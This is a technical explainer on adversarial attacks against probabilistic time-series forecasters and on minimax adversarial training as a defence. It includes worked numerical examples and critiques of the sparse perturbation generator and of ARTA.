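# Minimax adversarial training for forecasting models

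## Forecasting models, input attacks and adversarial training

A forecasting model estimates future values from a record of past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the last four days of demand, or the traffic on a road over the next few hours. Small, carefully chosen changes to that record can make the forecast badly wrong. Minimax adversarial training defends against this by setting up training as a game between the forecasting model and an opponent that alters its inputs, so that the model learns from altered records as well as clean ones. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, an Amazon paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) used a neural network, called the perturbation generator, as the opponent. Much of the work they built on came from image recognition.

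### A forecaster in miniature

Suppose three households have meters that record electricity use every hour. The forecasting model, or forecaster, takes the last four hours of readings from all three meters (twelve numbers) and forecasts the next two hours (six numbers). The four hours are the input window and the two hours are the horizon. In general there are d series, a window of T steps and a horizon of τ steps; x stands for the past values and z for the true future values, called the outcome. Real cases are larger but still moderate in size. In their electricity experiments, Liu and colleagues used ten series with a window of 96 hours (960 input numbers) and a horizon of 24 hours.

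The forecaster is multivariate, meaning that one model handles all three meters together, so its forecast for the first household can use readings from the other two. It is also probabilistic, meaning that it outputs a distribution instead of a single number. For the first household's next hour, this might be a bell curve with mean μ = 2.0 kilowatt-hours and spread s = 0.5.

Training pairs each window with the outcome that followed and adjusts the forecaster's parameters θ to raise the log-probability of that outcome. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. For a single value and a bell curve, the quantity to raise is

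$$\log p_\theta(z \mid x) = -\log\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^2 .$$

If the household goes on to use 2.5 kilowatt-hours, the forecast above scores −0.73. A mean of 2.4 would have scored −0.25. With the mean still at 2.0 but the spread reduced to 0.1, the score would have been −11.1. This measure penalizes a mistaken forecast far more when its spread is small, which matters when an attacker can move the mean.

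For a horizon longer than one step, the forecaster works through the steps in order, and the probability of the whole outcome is a product:

$$p_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

During training, the model predicts the second hour using the true value of the first. That value isn't available at prediction time, so the forecaster draws one at random from its own distribution for the first hour, uses it to predict the second, and repeats this through the horizon to produce one sample path. Liu and colleagues drew a hundred paths, which give a reasonably good estimate of the distribution. The value that ninety of them fall below is the forecaster's 90% quantile. *Adversarial Sparse Transformer for Time Series Forecasting*, by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, describes a known weakness of this method called error accumulation, which occurs because the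 model is trained on true values but has to build on its own errors at prediction time. The effect of a tampered input can carry forward to later hours in the same way.

To score a predictive distribution against what happened, forecasters commonly use the weighted quantile loss (wQL). Write ρ for a quantile level between 0 and 1 and ẑ for the forecaster's quantile at that level. Then

$$\mathrm{wQL}(\rho) = \frac{2\sum_{i,t}\left[\rho\,\max(z_{i,t}-\hat z^{(\rho)}_{i,t},0) + (1-\rho)\max(\hat z^{(\rho)}_{i,t}-z_{i,t},0)\right]}{\sum_{i,t}|z_{i,t}|},$$

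where i runs over series and t over time steps. Lower is better. Suppose the outcome is 10. A 90% quantile of 12 costs 0.04, and one of 8 costs 0.36, because the outcome should rarely land above the 90% mark. At ρ = 0.5 the formula reduces to the total absolute error of the median forecast divided by the total size of the outcomes. Liu and colleagues average over the nine levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

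### Tampering with the input

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Here the attacker acts at prediction time, after training has fixed the parameters, and can change only the past values fed to the forecaster, replacing x with x + δ. The added change δ is called the perturbation. Corrupting the training data is a different attack and needs different defences. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the parameters and can compute how each input number affects the forecast. They deliberately assume a strong attacker because a defence that withstands one is more likely to withstand attackers who know less.

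*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has white-box access but is limited to a rolling buffer of recent data in a live stream and to fewer than 10% of time steps. It still reports forecast errors up to 2.42 times higher, counting only the attacked steps.

The attacker cannot directly maximize the forecast error, because the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the attacker commonly chooses a false target, such as twice the forecast the model would have made on clean data. The attacker then searches for the perturbation δ that brings the mean forecast as close to that target as possible.

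The attacker also doesn't have to alter the series whose forecast they want to change. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to mislead a forecast of a stock's price. They could spread false news about the stock, but might well get caught. They could instead invest in a few other stock indices to shift those valuations, leaving the target stock's own data unaltered. A multivariate forecaster that has learned to use the link between the series will then change its forecast for the target. In the household example, if the model puts a weight of 0.3 on the second meter's latest reading when it forecasts the first household, raising that reading by one kilowatt-hour raises the first household's forecast by 0.3 kilowatt-hours, even though the first household's data is unchanged.

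Liu and colleagues demonstrate this kind of indirect attack on real electricity records, where changes to the history of series 5 make the forecast for series 1 less accurate. The attacker needs the multivariate model to do this well. A perturbation computed on a model that forecasts only series 5 did about a third as much damage.

The perturbation budget limits δ, since an attacker without limits could ruin any forecast by replacing the data with rubbish. Liu and colleagues let the attacker change any single past value by at most η and change at most κ series (the sparsity limit), and they don't allow changes to the target series. They set η to half the largest absolute value in the window, which is not small by everyday standards. The sparsity limit can hold exactly, or only on average if the attacker picks series at random.

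A cap on each value separately is a cap on the max norm of δ, its largest absolute entry. Some theory uses the Euclidean norm instead, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A change of 0.1 to each of 960 inputs has a max norm of 0.1 but a Euclidean norm of about 3.1, so a guarantee stated in one norm can be nearly useless in the other.

How does an attacker find a damaging δ? The cheapest method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L be the loss (for a forecaster, minus the log-probability of the outcome, or closeness to the false target) and let ε be the size limit. For small changes the loss behaves like a straight line in each input, with a slope given by the gradient. To climb as far as possible, move every input by the full ε in whichever direction its slope points up:

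$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, z)\right).$$

The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With 960 inputs, slopes of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each input adds only 0.005, but together they add 4.8. They used this effect to explain why tiny changes to an image can flip a classifier's answer, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the inputs being images.

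The straight-line approximation fails if the loss curves within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes by taking many shorter steps, recomputing the gradient each time, and clipping back anything that has strayed outside the limit:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, z)\right)\right).$$

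With ε = 0.1 and a step size α of 0.04, three steps in the same direction would reach 0.12, and the clip brings the change back to 0.1. Liu and colleagues use a variant that drops the sign and steps towards the false target. To meet the sparsity limit, they first run it allowing every series to change, then keep the κ permitted series with the largest total change and set the rest to zero. A better attack with the same κ might do more harm than this shortcut, because the changes it keeps were computed together with the ones it removes.

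### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also turned their attack into a training method. They trained an image classifier on an equal mix of clean and freshly attacked examples, which they described as learning to play an adversarial game. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the classifier's error rate under the gradient-sign attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its general form, borrowing from a tradition of robust optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

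$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, z)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. For each training example, it searches the budget S for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss L. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible, on average over the data. For a forecaster, L is minus the log-probability of the outcome given the perturbed window. During training, the attacker can see the outcome because the training data include it.

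The minimax objective is attractive because a small inner maximum for an input guarantees that no permitted perturbation of that input can cause a large loss. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large neural network. PGD finds a harmful perturbation that may not be the worst one, so a low training loss can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

Mądry and colleagues had experimental reasons for optimism. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, though they accepted that there might be isolated worse points. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. These 2017 results established the method, but they are for image classifiers and don't measure how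 well it works on time series.

In forecasting, "adversarial training" can also mean training a generative adversarial network (GAN). In GAN-based forecasters, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, the adversary is a second network that classifies sequences as real or forecast and does not change the inputs. *ForecastGAN* (Fatima and Rahimi, 2025) uses the term in both senses.

### From classifiers to forecasters

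*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presented the first attack on forecasters that output distributions. The gradient needed for the attack was hard to compute. An image classifier is an ordinary function of its input and can be differentiated directly, but the mean forecast several steps ahead is an average over random sample paths, with no formula to differentiate.

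Each sampled value can be written as μ + sξ, where ξ is a random draw that doesn't depend on the input. With the draws held fixed, each path is a deterministic function of the past values, so its gradient can be computed directly. In experiments on stock trading and electricity consumption, this worked better than the main alternative, the score-function estimator. That estimator weights the gradient of each path's log-probability by the statistic under attack, and its estimates tend to be very noisy.

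Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) then defined robustness for such forecasters in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. A forecaster is robust at an input x if every perturbation smaller than η moves its predicted distribution by less than a set amount at each step of the horizon. They measured this movement by Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal spread, it is the gap between their means.

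A forecaster that ignores its input and always outputs the same distribution passes this stability test perfectly but is useless. Yoon and colleagues therefore also want good performance on unattacked data, and any fair comparison needs both clean error, measured on unchanged inputs, and attacked error, measured on perturbed ones. Because their forecasters handled one series at a time, they did not find the indirect attack that Liu and colleagues later identified.

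### Random noise and smoothing

The simplest alternative to adversarial training is training on random noise. Before each training step, this method multiplies every past value by 1 + σξ, where ξ is a fresh standard normal draw, and leaves the outcome unchanged. With σ = 0.1, the level Liu and colleagues chose, a reading of 200 lands between 180 and 220 about two-thirds of the time. The method takes little computation and doesn't require simulating an attacker, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is inefficient because random changes mostly cancel. If 960 inputs matter equally, random changes of ±ε typically shift a linear model's output about 31 times less than changes of the same size whose signs an attacker chooses. Their control experiments on MNIST support this argument. Classifiers trained on two kinds of random noise still got 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images wrong, hardly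 different from having no defence. Noise may work better for forecasting, where ordinary measurement error is part of the problem, but it prepares a model poorly for deliberate attacks.

Randomised smoothing adds the noise at prediction time instead. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many noisy copies of an image and return the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p and the runner-up has probability r, they prove that no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(r)) can change it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the safe radius is 0.64. Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. More noise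 can give a larger radius but reduces accuracy on clean images, which on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

A forecaster has no class labels to vote on, so its smoothed version averages the predictive distributions over the noisy windows. Yoon and colleagues did this for single series. Liu and colleagues extended it to d series and proved that a perturbation δ can change the smoothed forecaster's cumulative probabilities by at most (√d/σ) times the Euclidean norm of δ. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with ten series the bound is informative only when that norm is below about a third of σ, which is tiny when spread over 960 inputs. The proof also assumes noise of a fixed size, but their experiments scale the noise to each reading, so the certificate does not cover the smoothed forecasters they tested. They also trained the underlying model on noisy data, so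 the smoothing method in their comparison combines noise training with averaging.

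## How the alternating training works, step by step

The mini-max defence of Liu and colleagues trains a forecaster alongside a perturbation generator. The generator replaces random noise, which prepares a forecaster for untargeted changes. Each round has two steps. In the attack step, the generator learns to make the current forecaster's predictions worse. In the likelihood step, the forecaster learns to predict the true outcome from windows that the generator has altered. The generator is used only during training.

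### Two objectives

The generator is a probability distribution q over perturbations. Given a window x, it produces a random δ, and its parameters φ determine which perturbations are likely. Its objective is the average damage

$$\ell_g = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)}\,\lVert z' - z\rVert^2 .$$

To estimate it, draw a perturbation, let the forecaster draw a sample path z′ from the altered window, and take the squared distance between that path and the true outcome z. The attack step adjusts φ to raise this average. The forecaster's objective is

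$$\ell_p = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(z \mid x+\delta)\right],$$

which is ordinary maximum likelihood with the altered window in place of the clean one. The outcome stays as it was, so the forecaster has to give high probability to what really happened while reading false data.

For a single value with forecast mean μ, spread s and outcome z, the expected damage is (μ − z)² + s². The generator can therefore increase the damage by pushing the mean away from the outcome or by making the forecaster less certain. Greater uncertainty can also raise the forecaster's log-probability when its mean is wrong. For example, if an altered window makes the mean miss by 0.68, widening the spread from 0.5 to 0.68 raises the log-probability from −1.15 to −1.03 and the expected damage from 0.71 to 0.92. Because both players gain from the same change, the game is general-sum.

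Liu and colleagues nevertheless write the whole problem as one formula, a minimum over φ and a maximum over θ of the sum of ℓ_p − ℓ_g over the training data. Taken literally, this would be a zero-sum game in which the generator would also lower the log-probability ℓ_p, because δ enters both terms, and the forecaster would also lower the squared error ℓ_g. Their pseudocode drops these cross terms, so the generator only raises ℓ_g and the forecaster only raises ℓ_p.

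The generator pushes the whole forecast away from the truth, in any direction, whereas a test-time attacker pushes a few chosen values toward a false target. The defender can't know which series an attacker will target, so Liu and colleagues let the generator alter any of them. The defender also can't know how many series an attacker will alter, and they set the limit at κ = 5 of the model's ten series throughout training.

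### Building the generator

The generator has to produce perturbations that leave most series alone. Liu and colleagues do this with what they call a sparse layer. For each series i it makes two random draws. One is a Gaussian change g_i, a full row of T values whose mean and spread depend on the window through parameters β. The other is a switch m_i, which is either 1 or 0. The perturbation for that series is the product m_i g_i, so a switch at 0 leaves the series untouched. The switch turns on with probability

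$$r_i = \frac{\kappa\,\sqrt{\gamma_i}}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\gamma_j}},$$

where the γ_i are positive weights, one per series. Together β and γ make up φ. To draw the switch, the program takes a standard normal number u_i and turns the switch on if u_i ≤ Φ⁻¹(r_i), which happens with probability r_i. The formula for r_i does not involve x. As written, then, the generator tailors the shape of its changes to each window but uses the same odds everywhere for which series to change.

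The square roots are there to keep the average number of changed series within κ. A Gaussian row is practically never exactly zero, so the number of changed series s(δ) equals the number of switches that are on, and its expected value is the sum of the probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\delta)] = \sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \sqrt{\gamma_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \gamma_i}} .$$

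By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ a_i b_i)² ≤ (Σ a_i²)(Σ b_i²). Setting a_i = √γ_i and b_i = 1 gives Σ√γ_i ≤ √d · √Σγ_i. Substituting this into the line above gives E[s(δ)] ≤ κ, with equality only when all the weights are equal.

The proof takes for granted that every r_i is a probability, and the formula doesn't ensure it. Take ten series and κ = 5, the setting used for the defence, and share the weight equally among some of the series while the rest get none:

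| Series sharing the weight | r for each of them | Expected number changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.12 | not valid |
| 1 | 1.58 | not valid |

A value of 1.58 is not a valid probability. The value of r_i exceeds 1 when a single series holds more than d/κ² (here 40%) of the total weight. This cannot happen if κ is at most √d, so with ten series a limit of 1 or 3 is safe and a limit of 5, 7 or 9 is not. Many numerical libraries return "not a number" for Φ⁻¹(1.58), and any comparison with that value counts as false, so in those libraries the switch would stay off for the series the generator weights most heavily. Capping r_i at 1 fixes this, and the bound on the average still holds because capping can only lower the sum.

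The table also shows that, even with capping, the generator can use less of its allowance as it concentrates on fewer series. A real attacker limited to five series would pick the five most useful and change all of them every time. If the sparse layer puts its weight on those five, it selects each one 71% of the time and all five together in only 18% of draws. It averages the full five only when it chooses evenly at random from all ten.

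Because the limit applies to the average, individual draws can still exceed it. With ten switches at 0.5, about 38% of draws change more than five series. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone who needs a firmer limit can run the layer with a smaller value, cκ. By Markov's inequality, each draw then stays within κ with probability at least 1 − c. This bound is very conservative. With c = 0.2 and κ = 5, it guarantees that at most 20% of draws exceed five on average, but with ten equal switches at 0.1, only about 0.015% do.

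### One round in pseudocode and in numbers

Liu and colleagues write each half of a round as a complete optimisation over the data. The version below instead takes one gradient step per half on a batch of windows, as is usual in practice.

```
inputs:  training pairs (x, z), sparsity limit κ, number of rounds n
start:   forecaster parameters θ, generator parameters φ = (β, γ)

repeat n times:

    # ATTACK STEP: hold θ fixed
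    for each pair (x, z) in the batch:
        for each series i:
            m_i = 1 with probability r_i(γ), otherwise 0    # alter it?
            g_i = Gaussian row, mean and spread from x and β # how?
            δ_i = m_i * g_i
        z' = one sample path from the forecaster, reading x + δ
        damage = squared distance between z' and z
    move φ a small step in the direction that raises average damage

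    # LIKELIHOOD STEP: hold φ fixed
    for each pair (x, z) in the batch:
        draw a fresh δ in the same way
        score = log-probability of the true z, given x + δ
    move θ a small step in the direction that raises average score

return θ                                    # φ has done its work
```

We can trace one round by hand using only the latest readings from the three households in the earlier example, x = (2.0, 2.0, 4.0) kilowatt-hours. The forecaster predicts the first household's next hour with mean 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ = 2.0 and spread 0.5. The true outcome is 2.5, so the clean log-probability is −0.73. With κ = 1 and equal weights, each switch has a one-in-three chance of turning on.

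Suppose only the second switch turns on in the attack step. The generator's Gaussian for that meter has mean −0.2 and spread 0.1, and the draw is one spread below the mean, so δ₂ = −0.3. The forecaster receives 1.7 for the second meter, and its mean drops to 1.91. It draws a noise value of 0.18 and samples z′ = 1.91 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 2.00. The damage is (2.00 − 2.5)² = 0.25. It would have been 0.17 with the same noise value and a clean window.

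The program then uses the chain rule to compute how the damage changes with the generator's settings. The damage changes by 2(z′ − z) = −1.0 per unit of z′. The sample z′ changes by 0.3 per unit of δ₂, and δ₂ changes one for one with the Gaussian's mean. The product is −0.3, so lowering the mean raises the damage. With a learning rate of 0.5, the mean moves from −0.2 to −0.35. The draw fell below the mean, so a wider spread would have lowered δ₂ further and raised the damage. The same update therefore widens the spread from 0.10 to 0.25. The first and third meters had their switches off, so their Gaussians don't change.

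For the likelihood step, suppose the second switch comes on again and the draw is again one spread below the mean. The updated generator gives δ₂ = −0.60, so the second reading becomes 1.4. The forecaster's mean falls to 1.82, and the log-probability of the true outcome falls to −1.15. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is (2.5 − 1.82)/0.5² times the reading that weight multiplies, or about 5.4, 3.8 and 10.9. With a learning rate of 0.005, the weights become 0.527, 0.319 and 0.154. On the same altered window, the mean rises to 2.12 and the log-probability to −0.52.

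All three weights rose, including the one on the tampered meter, because this forecast was too low. The defensive effect appears only over many windows. A forecaster already fitted to clean data is too high about as often as it is too low, so those corrections cancel. If δ₂ averages zero, the second weight is left with an average slope of −0.3 × E[δ₂²]/0.25, which pulls it towards zero. The forecaster therefore comes to rely less on a meter that the generator keeps altering. A steady shift in one direction is easier to undo, because a forecaster with a constant term can add the missing amount to every forecast, though this biases its forecasts on clean data.

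### Gradients through random draws

In that trace γ never moved. To see why, it helps to look at where the gradients come from.

The likelihood step is straightforward because once δ has a value, the altered window is ordinary input, and the log-probability of a known outcome has an explicit formula that the program can differentiate. The attack step, however, has to differentiate through two random draws, the Gaussian change δ and the forecast path z′. Both have the form "mean plus spread times standard noise", so the trick that Dang-Nhu and colleagues applied to sampled forecasts works for both. When the noise is held fixed, δ is a smooth function of β, and z′ is a smooth function of δ.

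One sample path per perturbation is enough for an unbiased estimate here, because ℓ_g averages squared distances. The test-time attack instead uses the squared distance between the *average* forecast and the false target. Estimating that average with the mean of n sample paths biases the result upward by the forecast variance divided by n.

Differentiating through the samples gives the wrong slope for the switch. Suppose u = 0.3. The switch is then off for every r below 0.618 and on for every r above it. Changing r from 0.333 to 0.334 leaves the switch off, so the computed slope is zero, and at the jump itself no slope exists. In the toy example, with δ₂ = −0.3, the expected damage is 0.60 when the switch is on and 0.50 when it is off. Overall it is 0.50 + 0.10r, so the true slope is 0.10.

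The sampling method that Liu and colleagues give for their probabilistic attack is not entirely differentiable, although they describe the attack that way. The distribution itself is differentiable, since its expected damage varies smoothly with γ while the probabilities stay valid. But they mention only reparameterised sampling and offer no separate estimator for the switch that selects which series to alter. A program written straight from their formulas would therefore leave γ at its starting values. The generator would learn how to alter each series but not which ones to choose, and with equal starting weights the forecaster would train against randomly chosen subsets.

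This difficulty arises with discrete choices in general. *Learning sparse transformations through backpropagation* (2018), which uses the name "sparse layer" for an unrelated construction, lists two common ways to approximate the missing gradient. One is REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator. For a single switch, it multiplies the damage by (m − r)/(r(1 − r)). In the toy example, with r = 1/3, this gives 1.8 when the switch is on and −0.75 when it is off. The weighted average is 0.10, which is the correct gradient, but each estimate is far from it, and the error is larger when ten switches flip at once.

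The other is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the hard switch with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{h}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{v}{1-v}\right]\right),$$

where v is a uniform random draw and h a "temperature". With r = 0.5 and v = 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.98. The soft switch has a usable gradient, but it alters every series a little, so the sparsity proof no longer applies during training. Lower temperatures come closer to a true switch and make the gradient less stable. Either method would give γ something to learn from.

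### What the published description leaves open

The most serious omission is a size limit on the generator's perturbations. Liu and colleagues list only κ as a limit on the generator, with no counterpart to the attacker's size limit η, and a Gaussian has no largest value. With a linear forecaster like the toy one, the attack step has no optimum, because the damage grows with the square of the perturbation and the generator can always do more harm by making its perturbations larger. In practice, the learning rate and the number of rounds presumably limit their size, which would make the effective perturbation budget a by-product of the training schedule.

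In the probabilistic attack used for testing, the perturbation is also supposed to stay within η, but no step in the pseudocode enforces this limit. A Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of η/2 would put 4.6% of its values outside the limit, or about four of the 96 hours in each altered series. A simple fix is to clip the sampled changes to the range from −η to η, or pass them through a smooth squashing function such as η·tanh. Both methods keep zeros at zero, which preserves sparsity. Clipping removes the gradient for any value beyond the limit, while squashing keeps a small one.

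The text also defines r_i incorrectly, as the probability that series i stays unchanged. The mixture formula and the proof use it as the probability of change, and the sparsity bound holds only under that reading. Implementing the text's definition with κ = 1 and ten equal weights would change nine series on average instead of one. The defence uses κ = 5, where the two readings coincide for ten equal weights, so the mistake would not show at the start of training.

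The forecaster's objective has no separate term for clean data. With ten independent switches, each set to 0.5, only one window in 1,024 is unaltered on average, so the forecaster hardly ever trains on the data it will mostly see in use. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this problem by also training on clean images.

The paper also omits the design of the network behind the Gaussian, the learning rates, the number of gradient steps in each half of a round, the number of perturbations drawn per window, and whether the forecaster starts from scratch or from a trained model. Anyone repeating the experiments has to choose these settings or take them from the code that Liu and colleagues released with GluonTS, an open-source forecasting library. The choices matter because a generator that learns much more slowly than the forecaster barely challenges it, and theory shows that alternating updates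 do not always converge.

### A trained generator or a fresh attack for every window

Liu and colleagues argue for the sparse layer partly on the grounds that gradient descent can't jointly optimise the two stages of their PGD attack, the search and the cut to κ series. That is a fair reason to want a better attack, but it doesn't rule out PGD for training. Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues treats each perturbation that PGD finds as fixed numbers and never differentiates through the attack with respect to the model's parameters. The likelihood step above treats δ the same way.

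The more important difference is that PGD uses the known outcome of each training example to set its direction, while the generator computes δ from the window alone. The outcome affects the generator only through its training objective.

Suppose the toy readings lead to an outcome of 2.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The forecast mean of 2.0 is then right on average, and its squared error is 0.25 without an attack. Both opponents can change only the second meter's reading, by 0.5. PGD lowers the reading when the outcome is 2.5 and raises it when the outcome is 1.5, so the mean is off by 0.65 in both cases and the squared error is 0.42. The generator cannot distinguish the two cases, so it makes the same change in both. If it lowers the reading, the mean is off by 0.65 in one case and 0.35 in the other, and the average squared error is 0.27. PGD therefore adds nearly eight times as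 much error as the generator.

Those numbers alone don't show which opponent is better to train against. A real attacker doesn't know the future, so the generator, which works without future values, is closer to the actual threat. PGD uses those values, so training against it partly prepares the forecaster for attacks that no real attacker could make. But a forecaster trained only against weaker attacks may fail against stronger ones.

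PGD adapts to the current forecaster immediately because it starts a new search on every window, and its clipping step enforces the size limit. A generator keeps what it has learned from earlier rounds, so it doesn't need a new search each time and may need less computation per round, but it can lag behind as the forecaster changes. It also has to handle every window with one set of parameters. A network that is too small, or stuck in a poor solution, will miss perturbations that a direct search would find. The generator's randomness is partly an advantage, because it exposes the forecaster to many different changes to the same window.

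### A learned opponent for anomaly detection

In *ARTA*, Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) apply the same kind of alternation to a related task, anomaly detection, and several of their choices avoid the problems above. Their detector reads a window of sensor data and returns a score A, where a high score warns that something is wrong. It trains only on normal data. In the main version, the detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the window and rebuilds it, and A is the rebuilding error. The opponent tries to make a normal window look abnormal.

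Instead of adding Gaussian changes, the opponent outputs a mask M with one number between 0 and 1 for each time step, shared by all sensors. The altered window is

$$\tilde X = M \odot X + (1-M)\odot B,$$

where ⊙ denotes multiplication entry by entry and B holds each sensor's average over the window. A mask value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it with the average. Every altered value therefore lies between the original reading and the sensor's mean, which limits its size with no need for clipping. The mask is continuous, so its gradient passes through without any special estimator. The price is a narrower opponent. It can flatten part of a record, as a failing sensor might, but it cannot push a reading up beyond its normal range or single out one sensor.

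The two losses to minimise are

$$L_G = -A(\tilde X) + \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1, \qquad L_D = A(X) + \gamma A(\tilde X),$$

for the generator and the detector, where ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask values and γ here is a single number unrelated to the switch weights. The same score appears in both losses with opposite signs, so the players' interests conflict more directly than in the forecasting version. The detector also has a clean term, and Hojjati and Armanfard train it alone for a few warm-up passes before the opponent joins in.

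Their sparsity penalty also has the wrong sign. They intend it to keep the altered region small, but M = 1 marks a step that is kept, so penalising large M rewards replacing more of the window. In a window of 100 steps, a mask that alters five incurs a penalty of 95λ, and a mask that alters all 100 incurs none. Penalising 1 − M would discourage large alterations, and their experiments fit that version better than the printed one. They report that the opponent spreads its changes over most of the window when the penalty is removed or very weak, which suggests that their code differs from the printed formula.

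Hojjati and Armanfard isolated the value of a learned opponent by comparing four versions of ARTA on ten datasets, using a score based on precision and recall on which higher is better. The full method averaged 0.40, compared with 0.30 without the sparsity penalty, 0.29 with a generator that does not adapt to the detector, and 0.23 with no generator. On one set of heart recordings, however, the non-adapting generator did worse than no generator, scoring 0.14 against 0.23. A version that scores anomalies by forecasting error, which is the closest to this report's subject, averaged about 0.37 with the full training.

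The average score also depends on γ, the weight on altered data. It peaks at 0.40 for an intermediate γ, and falls to 0.23 when γ is close to zero and 0.27 when γ is 10,000. Training against an adapting opponent can therefore improve a time-series model on ordinary data, provided clean windows still account for a substantial share of the loss.

There is much less evidence about deliberate attacks. The robustness tests add random corruption to the test data (isolated extreme values, slowly drifting noise and plain Gaussian noise), and ARTA loses accuracy more slowly than the three baselines. None of these tests uses an attacker who follows the detector's gradients. The accompanying theorem doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it only bounds how far the score of a *masked* window can move. The bound is tightest when the mask has replaced nearly all the data with averages, since a detector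 that receives only averages cannot react to tampering. In use, the detector receives the whole unmasked window, where the bound is loosest.

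## Exact calculation: small cases solved by hand

The game can be solved by hand for a forecaster with one input and one output. The solution shows what the game rewards when both players play perfectly, so learning rates and a badly trained generator don't affect the result. The three cases below are new, unpublished calculations, although published formulas cover part of the second case and provide a check on it. Experiments are needed to measure how large the same effects are in a neural network with 960 inputs.

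### Vague forecasts pay better than confident mistakes

Suppose that, given an altered window, the forecaster predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation s and a mean that differs from the outcome by r. The generator's payoff is then r² + s², and the forecaster's loss, the negative log-likelihood of the outcome, is log s + r²/(2s²) + 0.919. We compare two perturbations of the same window, one that makes the forecast both wrong and uncertain and one that leaves it wrong but confident.

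| Forecast | Miss r | Spread s | Generator's payoff | Forecaster's loss | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Vague miss | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.11 | 1.33 |
| Confident miss | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.73 | 1.30 |

The last column averages the quantile loss over the levels 0.1 to 0.9, before dividing by the size of the outcomes.

The generator's payoff is 8 for the vague miss and 2.5 for the confident miss. An opponent trying to make the true outcome look improbable would choose the confident miss. In a zero-sum game, the generator's payoff would be higher for perturbations that cause the forecaster a greater loss. Here the vague miss has the higher payoff but causes the smaller loss, so no rescaling of the payoff makes the game zero-sum.

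Taking the single written objective of Liu and colleagues literally would not be an improvement, because the defence would then depend on the units of the data. The generator would maximise the sum of its payoff and the forecaster's loss, which is 10.11 for the vague miss and 7.23 for the confident one. But the payoff is in squared units of the data and the loss is not. If the meter reported in tens of kilowatt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the sums would be −0.11 and 2.45, and the generator would switch to the confident miss.

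The two misses are about equally bad on the quantile loss, the score Liu and colleagues use for testing, so a user who cares about that score loses little if the generator favours vague misses. The mismatch is more worrying for users who care about the log-probability, or about never being confidently wrong, because training does little to push the generator toward inputs that cause confident mistakes.

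The mismatch between the payoff and the loss comes entirely from the spread, s. If s is fixed, both depend only on r² and increase with it, so the players have exactly opposite goals. A forecaster that outputs a single value and trains on squared error therefore has no mismatch.

### An argument for giving the players different objectives

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker and the defender should have different objectives. They work with image classifiers, which are judged by their error rate. The error on each image is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Researchers replace it with a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. When suitably scaled, the substitute is never smaller than the true error.

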